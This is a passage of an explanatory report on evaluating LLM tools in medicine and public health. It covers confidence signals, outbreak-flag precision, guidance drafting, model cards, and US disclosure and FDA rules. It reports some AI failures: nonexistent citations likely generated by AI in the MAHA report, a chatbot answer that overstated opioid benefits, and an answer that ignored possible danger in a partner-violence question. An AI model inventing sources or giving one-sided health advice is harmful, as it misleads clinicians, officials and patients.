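Qazi and colleagues' first trial compared flawed advice with good advice. Their second, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal of this kind on physicians. In it, 72 physicians with AI training solved six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of the recommendation and a coloured light.

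The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating its own advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red. If two models gave 100% and the third gave 99%, the light would be orange.

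Physicians shown the light and the accuracy statement scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few trials in which a confidence signal improved the work of physicians using a language model, and the light takes almost no extra time to read. But the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial also tested the light and the statement only together. The statement may have made physicians more careful with every case while the light added nothing, or the light may have produced the whole gain. The abstract gives one overall difference, without separate results for each colour or for flawed and correct advice, so we can't calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

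The light may have performed better because the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, rather than using mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. GPT-5.1 and the other two models could well give a low rating to a planted error that they would never have produced. An error that comes from the training data is harder to catch, because the raters may have learned it too. The red light also depends on calibration. If the three raters are overconfident, their average rating will seldom drop below the usual accuracy, and bad advice will show as orange.

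### Accuracy on similar cases

A confidence percentage is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A tool can instead show users how often it was right on similar past cases. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, recommend this to physicians based on an experiment with 272 people. They report that participants made better decisions when told the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, but not when told its overall accuracy.

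The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited adults in the United States online, none of whom took part as clinicians. All four of its authors also worked on the later paper. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. The AI was a conventional statistical model, not a language model, and was right about 32 of the 40. To find its accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model to group people by where the AI tended to make mistakes, then displayed the share the AI had got right in each group.

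| What participants saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both also scored above the AI's own 80%, so they seem to have worked out when to overrule it. But people shown the ordinary confidence score did at least as well as those shown the AI's accuracy on similar people, which a physician wouldn't guess from the later paper's title or abstract. Participants were also told if they were right after each decision, including those in ten practice rounds, whereas a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic may never find out whether another would have worked better.

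Even so, there is good reason to want this signal in a clinic, because it counts real results and an overconfident model can't inflate it. But it is hard to decide which past questions are similar enough to include. For the patient with a kidney infection who takes methotrexate, the hospital could count all questions about antibiotics, only those about patients with reduced kidney function, or only those about patients who also take methotrexate. A narrower group contains fewer past answers, which makes the estimate less certain. If the tool was right in 34 of 40 such cases, its observed accuracy is 85%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Someone also has to have checked whether each of those 40 answers was right.

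### Errors under a green light

Any confidence signal will sometimes be high when the answer is wrong. Behzad and colleagues designed their experiment to include such cases. The AI made eight errors, four with an appropriately low signal and four with a misleadingly high one.

When the signal correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong, it made people less likely to follow the AI's mistake. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the odds of following it were about 40% lower for those shown a confidence score and 45% lower for those shown the AI's accuracy on similar people. When the signal was misleading, the odds were higher than with no signal: 2.8 times as high with a confidence score and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar people.

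Gurney and colleagues describe the signal from similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the results of Behzad and colleagues, people followed the AI's confident mistakes less often with this signal than with the confidence score, though that difference could be due to chance. They still followed those mistakes more often with the signal than with the prediction alone.

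Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found the same pattern in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study of 184 members of the public solving 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate (high for correct advice, low for incorrect) and by two points when it was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues call this the difference between good and bad calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong in one of every ten answers it gives with 90% confidence. Users of a real tool see both kinds of label and can't tell which are misleading.

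A low-confidence label on correct advice was also harmful, because it made participants much more likely to stick with their own wrong answers. A developer who lowered every confidence score to be safe would therefore cause some of these errors.

People may also ignore the signal and follow the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants' accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 25% without AI to between 54% and 61% with it. Participants who also saw the AI's predicted probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer.

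For a clinician, the main risk of a green light is that she stops looking. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that without a light she catches half the errors by giving every recommendation the same quick check. With a light, she looks hard at the ones with a warning and barely glances at the rest. These invented numbers show how much then depends on the light:

| | No light | Light warns of 14 errors | Light warns of 6 errors |
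|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught after a warning | – | 12 of 14 | 5 of 6 |
| Errors caught without a warning | 10 of 20 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
| Errors she misses | 10 | 7 | 14 |

She misses fewer errors overall with the better light, but five of the seven she still misses came with no warning. She would be better off with no light than with the worse one. She is unlikely to notice which light she has, because most green recommendations are right with either, and how many are right also depends on how rare errors are. The hospital could find out by checking a random sample of green recommendations.

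The doctor can protect herself by treating a green signal as the absence of a warning rather than a completed check, and by still looking for findings that would refute the output when a mistake could do serious harm.

### When the tool declines to answer

When a tool abstains, it can't mislead a doctor whose own judgment was right, but it also withholds answers that would have been correct. The invented tool from the start of this section gave 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 were right, and 40 at 70%, of which 30 were right. If its developer makes it abstain below 80% confidence, the doctor loses those 30 correct answers, and the share of right answers among those she still sees rises only from 78% to 80%.

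The trade-off is much better if the signal separates right answers from wrong ones well. Suppose another tool also gets 78 of 100 answers right, but is right on 57 of its 60 confident answers and only 21 of the other 40. The same cut-off then raises the accuracy of the answers shown from 78% to 95% and withholds 21 correct answers.

No confidence threshold suits every use, as Boie and colleagues point out. A higher threshold means fewer confident errors, but it also withholds more correct answers. Boie and colleagues describe this trade-off backwards, writing that a lower threshold means fewer confident errors. A hospital might want a high threshold for drug doses and a low one for a list of diagnoses to consider, where leaving out a diagnosis may do much more harm than suggesting a wrong one.

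A developer could make a tool like CORA abstain when its confidence is low or when its search finds too little evidence. CORA found enough evidence for fewer than half of the original questions, so a strict evidence rule would have left the doctor without an answer more than half the time. She might well then go back to a general chatbot, which would answer every question.

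## Acting on output in public health work

A doctor who doubts a tool's advice can examine her patient again, and in a week she can see whether the treatment worked. A public health officer who reads "possible rise in gastroenteritis in the north of the county" has no patient to examine, only several hundred notes written by other people, and she may never learn whether the rise was real. The UK's Food Standards Agency estimates that germs associated with food cause 2.4 million illnesses a year, according to Food Safety News' *UKHSA investigates use of AI in outbreak detection* (2025). Only 16,400 of these, fewer than one in 140, lead to hospital treatment, and most cases are never formally diagnosed, so there is no test result to compare with a model's output.

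Errors also reach more people. A wrong dose in a chatbot's reply puts one patient at risk, while a wrong sentence in a leaflet can mislead every household that receives it. But an agency has to check the leaflet only once, so it can spend two days on the review, far longer than a doctor could spend on a single prescription. It has much less time during an outbreak. According to the review *LLMs in Public Health*, authorities often have to decide in real time and under substantial uncertainty when to declare an outbreak or how to allocate scarce vaccines. They also have to defend these decisions in public, and an officer who closes a restaurant has to give the owner a better reason than that the software flagged it.

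### Sorting outbreak reports

Suppose a model reads 10,000 emergency department notes and flags possible early signs of an outbreak. Of the 10,000 notes, 100 are true signals. The model flags 90% of the true signals (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other notes unflagged (its specificity).

| | True signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
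| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are real, or about 15%. The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are 99 times as many notes without a signal as with one, so a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false flags. Epidemiologists know this problem from screening tests. They call the share of positive results that are correct the positive predictive value, and machine learning researchers call it precision.

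The model is still useful. At a minute each, reading all 10,000 notes would take 167 hours, while spending five minutes on each flag takes 49. But the benefit depends on how common true signals are and on where the developer sets the cut-off for a flag:

| Setting | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Signals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Only 10 true signals among the 10,000 notes | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 1 |
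| Stricter cut-off (sensitivity 80%, specificity 99%) | 80 | 99 | 45% | 20 |

In a quiet month, staff would dismiss about 55 false flags for every real one, and they could easily get into the habit of dismissing them all. The stricter cut-off removes most of that work but doubles the number of missed signals. This may be a good trade if one outbreak usually produces many notes, because staff need to catch only some of them, but it would be a bad trade for a disease such as botulism, where a single case matters.

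Missed signals are much harder to find than false flags, because nobody reads the notes the model didn't flag. Checking a random sample of those notes doesn't help much. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged notes are true signals, so a sample of 500 has a 58% chance of containing none. A department can learn more by running the model on notes from past outbreaks it has already investigated and counting how many the model flags.

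### The evidence beside each flag

Staff can work through 585 flags quickly only if they can see why most of the false ones are false. An explanation written by the model may not help, because a sentence like "Several patients report gastrointestinal symptoms, which may indicate a common source" would sound equally reasonable beside a true or a false flag. In the skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, explanations of this kind made lay people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

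It would be more useful to show facts from the records, and to have ordinary software retrieve them so that the model can't invent any. For an invented flag about bloody diarrhoea in one town, staff might see this:

| Beside the flag | Example | False alarm it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words, with a link to the note | "Bloody diarrhoea since Tuesday" | The note said "no blood" |
| Place and date when the illness began | Five people fell ill between 3 and 5 June | Old illnesses that reached the system late |
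| The usual number for the place and season | Seven notes this week, usually one to three | Normal variation |
| Links between reports | Seven notes but only five patients | One patient counted several times |
| Laboratory results | Two positive, three pending | An illness with another known cause |

If this lets staff dismiss 400 of the false flags in a minute each, and the other 185 flags still take five minutes each, the total time falls from 49 hours to 22. A flag with no date of illness may be a data problem, but it could also be the first report of something new, so a missing date isn't a reason to dismiss it.

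### Coding free text

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has tested whether LLMs can find reports of food poisoning in restaurant reviews. UKHSA's *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (2025) suggests that this could catch cases that existing monitoring misses, but that the agency must first solve problems with access to the reviews and data quality.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (Harris, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) reports the agency's earlier tests of seven families of open models on 16 tasks that involved classifying text or extracting information from it. The researchers gave the models no worked examples and scored them by micro-F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. Every model scored above 80% at recognizing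 gastrointestinal illness, but all scored below 60% on a task called contact classification. These models are old now, but the gap between tasks is a good reason to test a tool on the exact task it will do.

Tests like these count a model's answer as correct when it agrees with the people who labelled the text. If a reviewer writes that the prawns made her ill, a model that labels the review as illness is scored as correct, even if she caught norovirus from her son. So a high score shows that the model can replace a human reader, but not that the reviews are a good guide to outbreaks.

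A model can also get a high score when many of its flags are false. If each text gets exactly one label, micro-F1 across all labels equals accuracy. The invented model above labels 9,495 of 10,000 notes correctly, so its micro-F1 would be 95%, although 85% of its flags are false.

Two staff members can check a tool that codes free text by labelling a random sample before they see the model's labels, then comparing the results. They should check agreement separately for each category and for groups such as people who write in a second language, because overall agreement can be high even when the model misses most reports from one group.

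A department that needs only a total can correct it for the model's known error rates:

**True share** = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, 5.85% of notes have a flag, so the true share is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 1%, or 100 notes. The formula gets the total right even though most individual flags are wrong, but for rare events it needs a very accurate figure for specificity. If the department assumed a specificity of 96%, it would estimate 215 signals, and at 94% the estimate would be below zero.

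Model updates are also risky because small changes in error rates can have a large effect on the count. If an update lowered specificity from 95% to 94%, the model would produce 99 more false flags per 10,000 notes. The weekly total would rise by 17% with no change in anyone's health, which would look like the start of an outbreak on a chart. Staff can check for this by running both versions on the same week's notes before they switch.

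Researchers also use LLMs to find themes in survey answers. For *An opportunity to seize or a threat to mitigate?*, Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues surveyed 188 UK public health specialists about AI. One researcher read every free-text answer and grouped the ideas into themes before the team asked ChatGPT to challenge them. The team kept the suggestions that the data fully supported and coded the answers by hand. Because a person had already read every answer, the team could recognize a theme that sounded good but didn't match the data.

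### Summarizing evidence

In May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. Kennedy said that it used "gold-standard" science. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of the MAHA report's more than 500 sources didn't appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of one of them, told NOTUS that she hadn't written it.

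Other sources existed but didn't support the text. The commission cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy works as well as drugs or better, but the review didn't include therapy. It cited a study of college students in a passage about children's sleep. It also attributed one of the nonexistent papers to the lung specialist Harold Farber. He had done similar research, but only on a single insurance programme in Texas with data from 2011 to 2015, and he called the report's national conclusion "clearly an overgeneralization" of that work.

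The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". A health department spokesperson said that the department had corrected minor errors and that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". Within hours, a new version of the report replaced all seven references. NOTUS found that five of the replacements were completely different sources and two were real studies by the same authors. A news article replaced the paper attributed to Keyes. *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) describes how the White House initially noted its changes in the document but later stopped recording them, and how the corrections introduced new errors. By then the New York Times had found two more nonexistent papers.

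The government hasn't confirmed that anyone used AI. Leavitt said she couldn't comment, and the health department didn't answer the question. PolitiFact called generative AI a likely cause of the false citations, and Dyer reports that officials removed a tag associated with OpenAI's software from many citations. The tag is strong evidence that somebody used an AI tool to find or format some of the sources, but it doesn't show how the seven false ones got in.

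The replacement citations in the MAHA report are more worrying than the original mistakes. An author who bases a claim on a study has to reconsider the claim if the study turns out not to exist. The government changed the sources but stood by the conclusions, so at least some of the citations probably weren't the basis for the claims beside them. Georges Benjamin, the director of the American Public Health Association, said that nobody could use the report to make policy "because you can't believe what's in it", according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

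An agency could have caught the seven false references in about a day. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies* reports 522 citations, and looking them all up at a minute each takes less than nine hours. Checking a random sample of 50 wouldn't have been enough, since it would have had only about an even chance of including any of the seven. Checking whether a source supports its claim takes much longer. The NOTUS reporters spent five days on the citations. An agency with less time can check that every source exists, then read the ones behind its main recommendations in full.

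### Drafting and translating guidance

Public health staff can ask a model about current guidance or have it draft new text for the public. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), a study by UKHSA researchers, measured how accurately models answer questions about existing guidance. The researchers used an LLM to generate about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 687 UK government documents. They also asked 760 of the questions without the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. Another model graded these answers against the correct answer and passages from the guidance. None of the models could search the web.

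| Model | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Phi-4-14B | 87% | 39% |

GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score, 12 points above GPT-4o, mostly because GPT-4o refused some questions. But GPT-4.5 did worse than GPT-4o when the models had to write their own answers. So an agency that wants a model to write text can't rely on a multiple-choice score to choose one. Newer models probably do better, and a tool that searches current guidance should too, but multiple-choice questions would still be the wrong way to test their writing.

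The models' main faults were leaving out guidance or contradicting it, and o1's problems often involved the timing of an intervention. Models also scored higher on guidance for the public than on guidance for professionals (86% and 70% for o1). Harris and colleagues find this reassuring because members of the public are probably the users at highest risk. It is less reassuring for public health staff, who are more likely to ask about professional guidance.

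The best models beat a human score of 88% on multiple-choice questions, but the five people who took the test weren't public health specialists and had about two minutes per question with a search engine. This doesn't show that a model writes better guidance than a trained officer.

Models can also help staff find contradictions between existing documents. Slides from UKHSA outline the method:

1. Software splits the guidance into short passages.
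2. A model decides whether each passage contains a recommendation.
3. The software finds other passages that resemble it.
4. The model decides whether the two passages disagree.

The third step saves a lot of work. The documents that Harris and colleagues collected contained 7,946 usable passages with recommendations, which would make almost 32 million pairs. But if two passages contradict each other in very different words, the search may never pair them, and staff won't know about the contradiction. An officer can easily check the contradictions that the model does report by reading both passages side by side. Some will have a good explanation, for example that one passage is for schools and the other for care homes.

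Translation needs other checks. Suppose the English text says "stay at home until 48 hours after your symptoms stop", and the translation says "stay at home for 48 hours". Someone who is ill for three days would go back to work while still infectious. A second translator who translates the text back into English without seeing the original would reveal the omission. A model is less suited to this because its training data probably includes many copies of the standard advice, so it may restore the missing words.

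An agency can't tell from a back-translation whether readers will understand the text. In a focus group study by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, a public health director said she had tried to use LLMs to adapt health information for Spanish speakers with a fourth-grade reading level, but couldn't get messages that would work in practice. Another participant ran many focus groups to create and evaluate vaccine materials. An agency can ask a few people from the intended audience to read a draft and explain what they would do. If their answer isn't what the agency meant, such as staying at home for two days, the draft needs more work.

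### Risks that professionals and the public named

In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten public health professionals and ten members of the public to list the possible harms of getting health information from LLMs. Separate groups discussed vaccines, opioid use disorder and intimate partner violence. The members of the public in the opioid and violence groups had personal experience of the problem. Before listing harms, all participants saw answers from ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews to questions adapted from Reddit.

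One question was whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time. The model's answer was that toxic relationships can change if both partners are committed to change. Professionals and survivors objected strongly because the person asking might be in danger, and the answer neither mentioned that possibility nor included a question about it. Fact-checking wouldn't have revealed this fault, because every sentence in the answer could be true of some relationships.

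Another answer, about long-term opioid use for chronic pain, emphasized the benefits and played down the risks. One professional said it was perhaps the most positive description of it she had ever seen. None of the four members of the public in the opioid group raised a concern. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that an agency shouldn't rely on users' complaints to find out whether its chatbot gives one-sided advice.

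The researchers grouped the harms into 11 risks across four dimensions and wrote questions for agencies to discuss before adopting a tool. The last column paraphrases one question from each dimension.

| Dimension | Risks | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Poor support, including in a crisis; reinforced misconceptions; new barriers to seeking help | How harmful is it to miss a crisis, compared with seeing one where there is none? |
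| Human-centred care | Less trust in professionals and less human support; missed chances to offer help; impersonal care | When do professionals offer help before anyone asks? |
| Information ecosystems | Lower quality of information; weaker critical thinking; wider inequity | What happens to people who need the tool but can't get access to it? |
| Technology accountability | Unclear rules and standards; loss of privacy | What does the tool collect, and how does it store and use it? |

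The vaccine groups were more concerned about misinformation, the opioid groups about advice that didn't fit the individual, and the violence groups about safety and the loss of human support. A department planning a chatbot for opioid users could therefore start with the first dimension. That dimension's question about a crisis involves the same trade-off as the cut-off for outbreak flags. If the chatbot refers every user to an emergency line, it won't miss an overdose, but people looking for information about treatment may stop using it.

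The taxonomy lists harms that people feared, so an agency can't use it to estimate how often each harm occurs. The researchers asked about negative consequences, and the taxonomy omits the benefits that people with lived experience also mentioned, such as free access. Zhou and colleagues based the questions on what participants had said, so the sessions couldn't test whether the questions improve decisions. Because the participants discussed information for the public, the taxonomy is a poor guide to risks in surveillance or forecasting.

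### Forecasting

A department might give a model recent case counts and local news and ask how many people with flu will need a hospital bed next week. Staff can check this forecast better than most other outputs because they can later compare it with the actual count. To do this, they need to save every forecast on the day the model makes it, with both the single number and the range.

Calibration applies to ranges as well as answers. Suppose the model gives a range each week that should contain the true count 90% of the time. Over 40 weeks, about 36 of the counts should fall within their ranges. If only 28 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the hospital will run out of beds more often than it expects.

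Staff should also compare the model with a simple forecast, such as assuming that next week will be the same as this week. If the model is wrong by 30 admissions on average and the simple forecast by 32, the model adds very little. Staff should make a separate comparison for the weeks when admissions start to rise or fall, because that is when managers need a forecast and when the simple one does worst. A season has only a few such weeks, so it can take years to find out whether a model forecasts them well.

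Testing a language model on past seasons is faster than waiting for a new one but can be misleading. If its training text included articles about the winter of 2022, it may repeat the date of the flu peak from them instead of predicting it. A fair test uses only dates after the training data ends and gives the model only the figures that staff had at the time. Hospitals often report late, so the count for a given week can keep rising for a month.

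A good forecast may not come true if people act on it. If a department predicts a measles outbreak, vaccinates 5,000 children and then sees only three cases, the forecast may have been wrong or the campaign may have worked. The department can't score the forecast by counting cases, because it could wrongly mark the model down for a warning that prevented the outbreak.

### Who does the checking

Many health departments have few staff trained to run these checks. More than 60% of local health departments in the United States had no dedicated informatics staff in 2024, and only 5% were using AI, according to a release on PR Newswire. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, a 2024 survey of people training as field epidemiologists in Canada, the United States and Europe, 20% had received training in AI and 42% didn't know whether their institution had a policy on it.

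Roy-Highley and colleagues surveyed UK specialists between December 2024 and March 2025 and found that 78% knew of no guidelines on AI in their field. 9% were aware of the measures used to evaluate AI models, and 3% felt confident using them to judge a model. Of the twelve respondents with some responsibility for decisions about AI, only one felt comfortable evaluating every aspect of an AI product that the survey listed. The researchers recruited partly through a mailing list for people interested in AI, so the profession as a whole may know even less.

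The survey's finding that 54% use generative AI in their work is much weaker, because only 39 people answered that question. Even if those 39 were typical, the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 68%. In a separate survey of 141 UKHSA staff, the figure was 42%. Of the 21 users in the first survey, nine had free personal accounts, which their employers probably can't monitor.

The shortage of skills may be less serious than it appears from these figures. Roy-Highley and colleagues point out that precision is the same thing as the positive predictive value of a screening test, which every epidemiologist learns. Someone who can evaluate a screening programme can calculate precision for outbreak flags. Labelling a sample of notes takes knowledge of disease and a spreadsheet, but also time that a small department may not have.

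U.S. state and territorial health agencies mostly use AI for less specialized work. ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* reports that 30% use it to create content or reports, while 14% use it for disease surveillance, anomaly detection or emergency response. Their policies most often cover data governance, privacy and security (81%), and 59% address evaluation and accountability. Rules that keep patients' names out of a chatbot don't prevent false references from appearing in a published report, so agencies that draft documents with AI also need rules for checking its output.

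*Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives state, tribal, local and territorial agencies practical steps for adopting generative AI and writing their own policies. According to the Network for Public Health Law, CDC published it in 2026 with two other guides, one on AI agents in research and one on disclosing the use of generative AI in scientific work.

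### Which findings from clinicians apply

Some results from clinical trials probably apply to public health staff. In the CORA study, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the tool's wrong one. A public health officer reviewing a draft guideline also compares claims with sources, and she may know less about the subject than those physicians knew about dermatology. Primary care doctors also missed errors planted in drafted messages, and staff who approve leaflets could miss errors in fluent text in the same way.

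The results on alerts are harder to apply. At Penda Health, nearly all the reviewed advice in red alerts was sound, so it made sense to get clinical officers to follow more of it. But if public health staff acted on every flag in the example above, they would start 495 needless investigations. They need to get better at judging which flags to investigate, and the Penda studies didn't test how to teach that.

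Writing down a judgment before reading the tool's answer works for a forecast or a question about evidence, but not for 10,000 notes that nobody has read. Without that first judgment, researchers also can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. The clinical trials mostly tested people who decided alone, whereas a guidance document may go through five reviewers. They could catch more errors than one reviewer would, or fewer if each assumes that somebody else checked the references.

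A department could test its own flags at little expense by giving 200 old ones, 30 of them real, to two groups of staff. One group would see the facts from the records beside each flag, and the other would see only the model's explanation. The department could then compare how many of the 30 real flags each group kept, how many false flags it pursued and how long it took.

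## Judging a tool from its documents and from local tests

A department considering buying a tool has to judge it before anyone there has used it, based on the maker's documents and whatever tests the department can run on old records. After launch, it can also review real outputs, which are the best evidence of how the tool handles the department's patients.

### What a model card is good for

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how they built and tested it. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Companies that make general-purpose models often publish system cards, and much of the text covers misuse and dangerous behaviour. A ward manager who wants to know how often a model leaves a drug out of a discharge summary needs test results for that task, which a general model's card may well not include.

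Here is part of an invented card for a tool that drafts discharge summaries:

| Item | Entry on the card | How the department can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Drafts for adult medical wards, for a doctor to edit and sign | Plan time for editing |
| Uses outside its scope | Children, maternity, intensive care | Switch the tool off on those wards |
| Tested population | 1,200 hospital stays at two teaching hospitals, all notes in English | Run its own test if many patients need interpreters |
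| Error types | A medicine missing from 4% of drafts, an invented finding in 1% | Tell doctors to check the medicines first |
| Update policy | Up to four new versions a year, with 30 days' notice | Plan a test for each version |

The line about errors is the most useful to a busy doctor. If the card gave only an overall accuracy of 95%, she wouldn't know where to look for mistakes.

But the 4% is an average. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,200 test patients took fewer than ten medicines, and the tool left a medicine out of 20 of their drafts (2%). The other 200 took ten or more, and it left a medicine out of 28 of theirs (14%). The total is 48 drafts, or 4%. A doctor who relied on the card for a patient taking 15 medicines would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three. Even if the card listed both groups, she couldn't tell from it whether the draft on her screen was faulty. The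 card also couldn't cover anything the hospital adds, such as its own abbreviations or a template that puts allergies on the last page.

Hospitals can use an existing template instead of designing their own card. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* provides one from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), which first made such a label for a model called Sepsis Watch. Anyone may adapt the template, and a hospital can ask a vendor to fill it in.

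### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

Since the start of 2025, a federal rule has given many American clinicians access to this kind of information, but they are about to lose it. ONC, the office in the US health department that certifies electronic record systems, finalized the rule, known as HTI-1, in December 2023. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to describe a decision support tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. Healthcare Dive reported that the rule also covered known risks and how the developer maintains and updates the tool. DIHI counts 31 required items, which ONC calls source attributes. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their managers and developers to show them these attributes.

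The rule applied only to developers of certified record systems, so it did not provide source attributes to a doctor who opened ChatGPT in a browser. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* concluded that the rule would probably cover large language models if a certified developer supplied them to support decisions.

On October 28, 2026, ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on December 28. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists what it removes: the source attributes, users' access to them, and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers also no longer have to test safety-related design with users and report the results; they can instead attest that they meet the standard. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC justifies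 the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give them more time for what providers need.

ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and eventually removed 14, but it went ahead with the cut to source attributes despite objections. The American Hospital Association had asked for the decision support criterion to remain unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians complained that they would now have to vet AI themselves. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of the year.

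### Whether anyone reads the cards

ONC's reasoning starts from developers' reports that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), written before the final rule, adds that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

This is weak evidence against model cards. Developers have to write the cards and would benefit if the requirement were repealed. The rule let them put the information behind a link, so low use may partly reflect how hard it was to find. ONC also proposed the repeal on December 29, 2025, when the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which is little time to show a benefit. And a card can protect patients even if most clinicians never read it. If one pharmacist on the purchasing committee notices that nobody tested the tool on people with kidney failure, she can stop a bad purchase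 for the whole hospital.

Still, the developers are probably right that few clinicians looked at the cards. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, and doctors may give them just as little attention. Many of those who did look may not have understood the numbers, since hardly any of the specialists surveyed by Roy-Highley and colleagues felt confident using such measures. A department can easily check whether its own staff understand a card by giving it to ten of them with a few questions, such as whether they may use the tool for a 15-year-old.

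After December, American hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it in their contracts. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their agreements for this reason. Large hospital groups are in a good position to insist, since developers have already written cards for their existing tools. Small clinics have much less bargaining power and fewer staff to run the tests that could replace a card.

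### FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but the law exempts some clinical decision support. The agency explains how it applies the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

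1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing her judgment.
4. Its maker intends it to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

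A few of FDA's examples show when it would enforce the device rules. It doesn't intend to enforce them against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but it would if the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Software may summarize a radiologist's written findings, but software that finds them in the scan is a device, as is any decision support for patients.

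Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis may therefore not be a device, even if doctors use it for diagnosis every day.

The new guidance relaxes one requirement of the 2022 version. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments. FDA now accepts a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. This allows shorter answers, but in practice the tool determines whether there is only one option. In the earlier example of the patient with flank pain, the doctor's question described a "simple UTI", and a tool that relied on this description could give a single, wrong recommendation.

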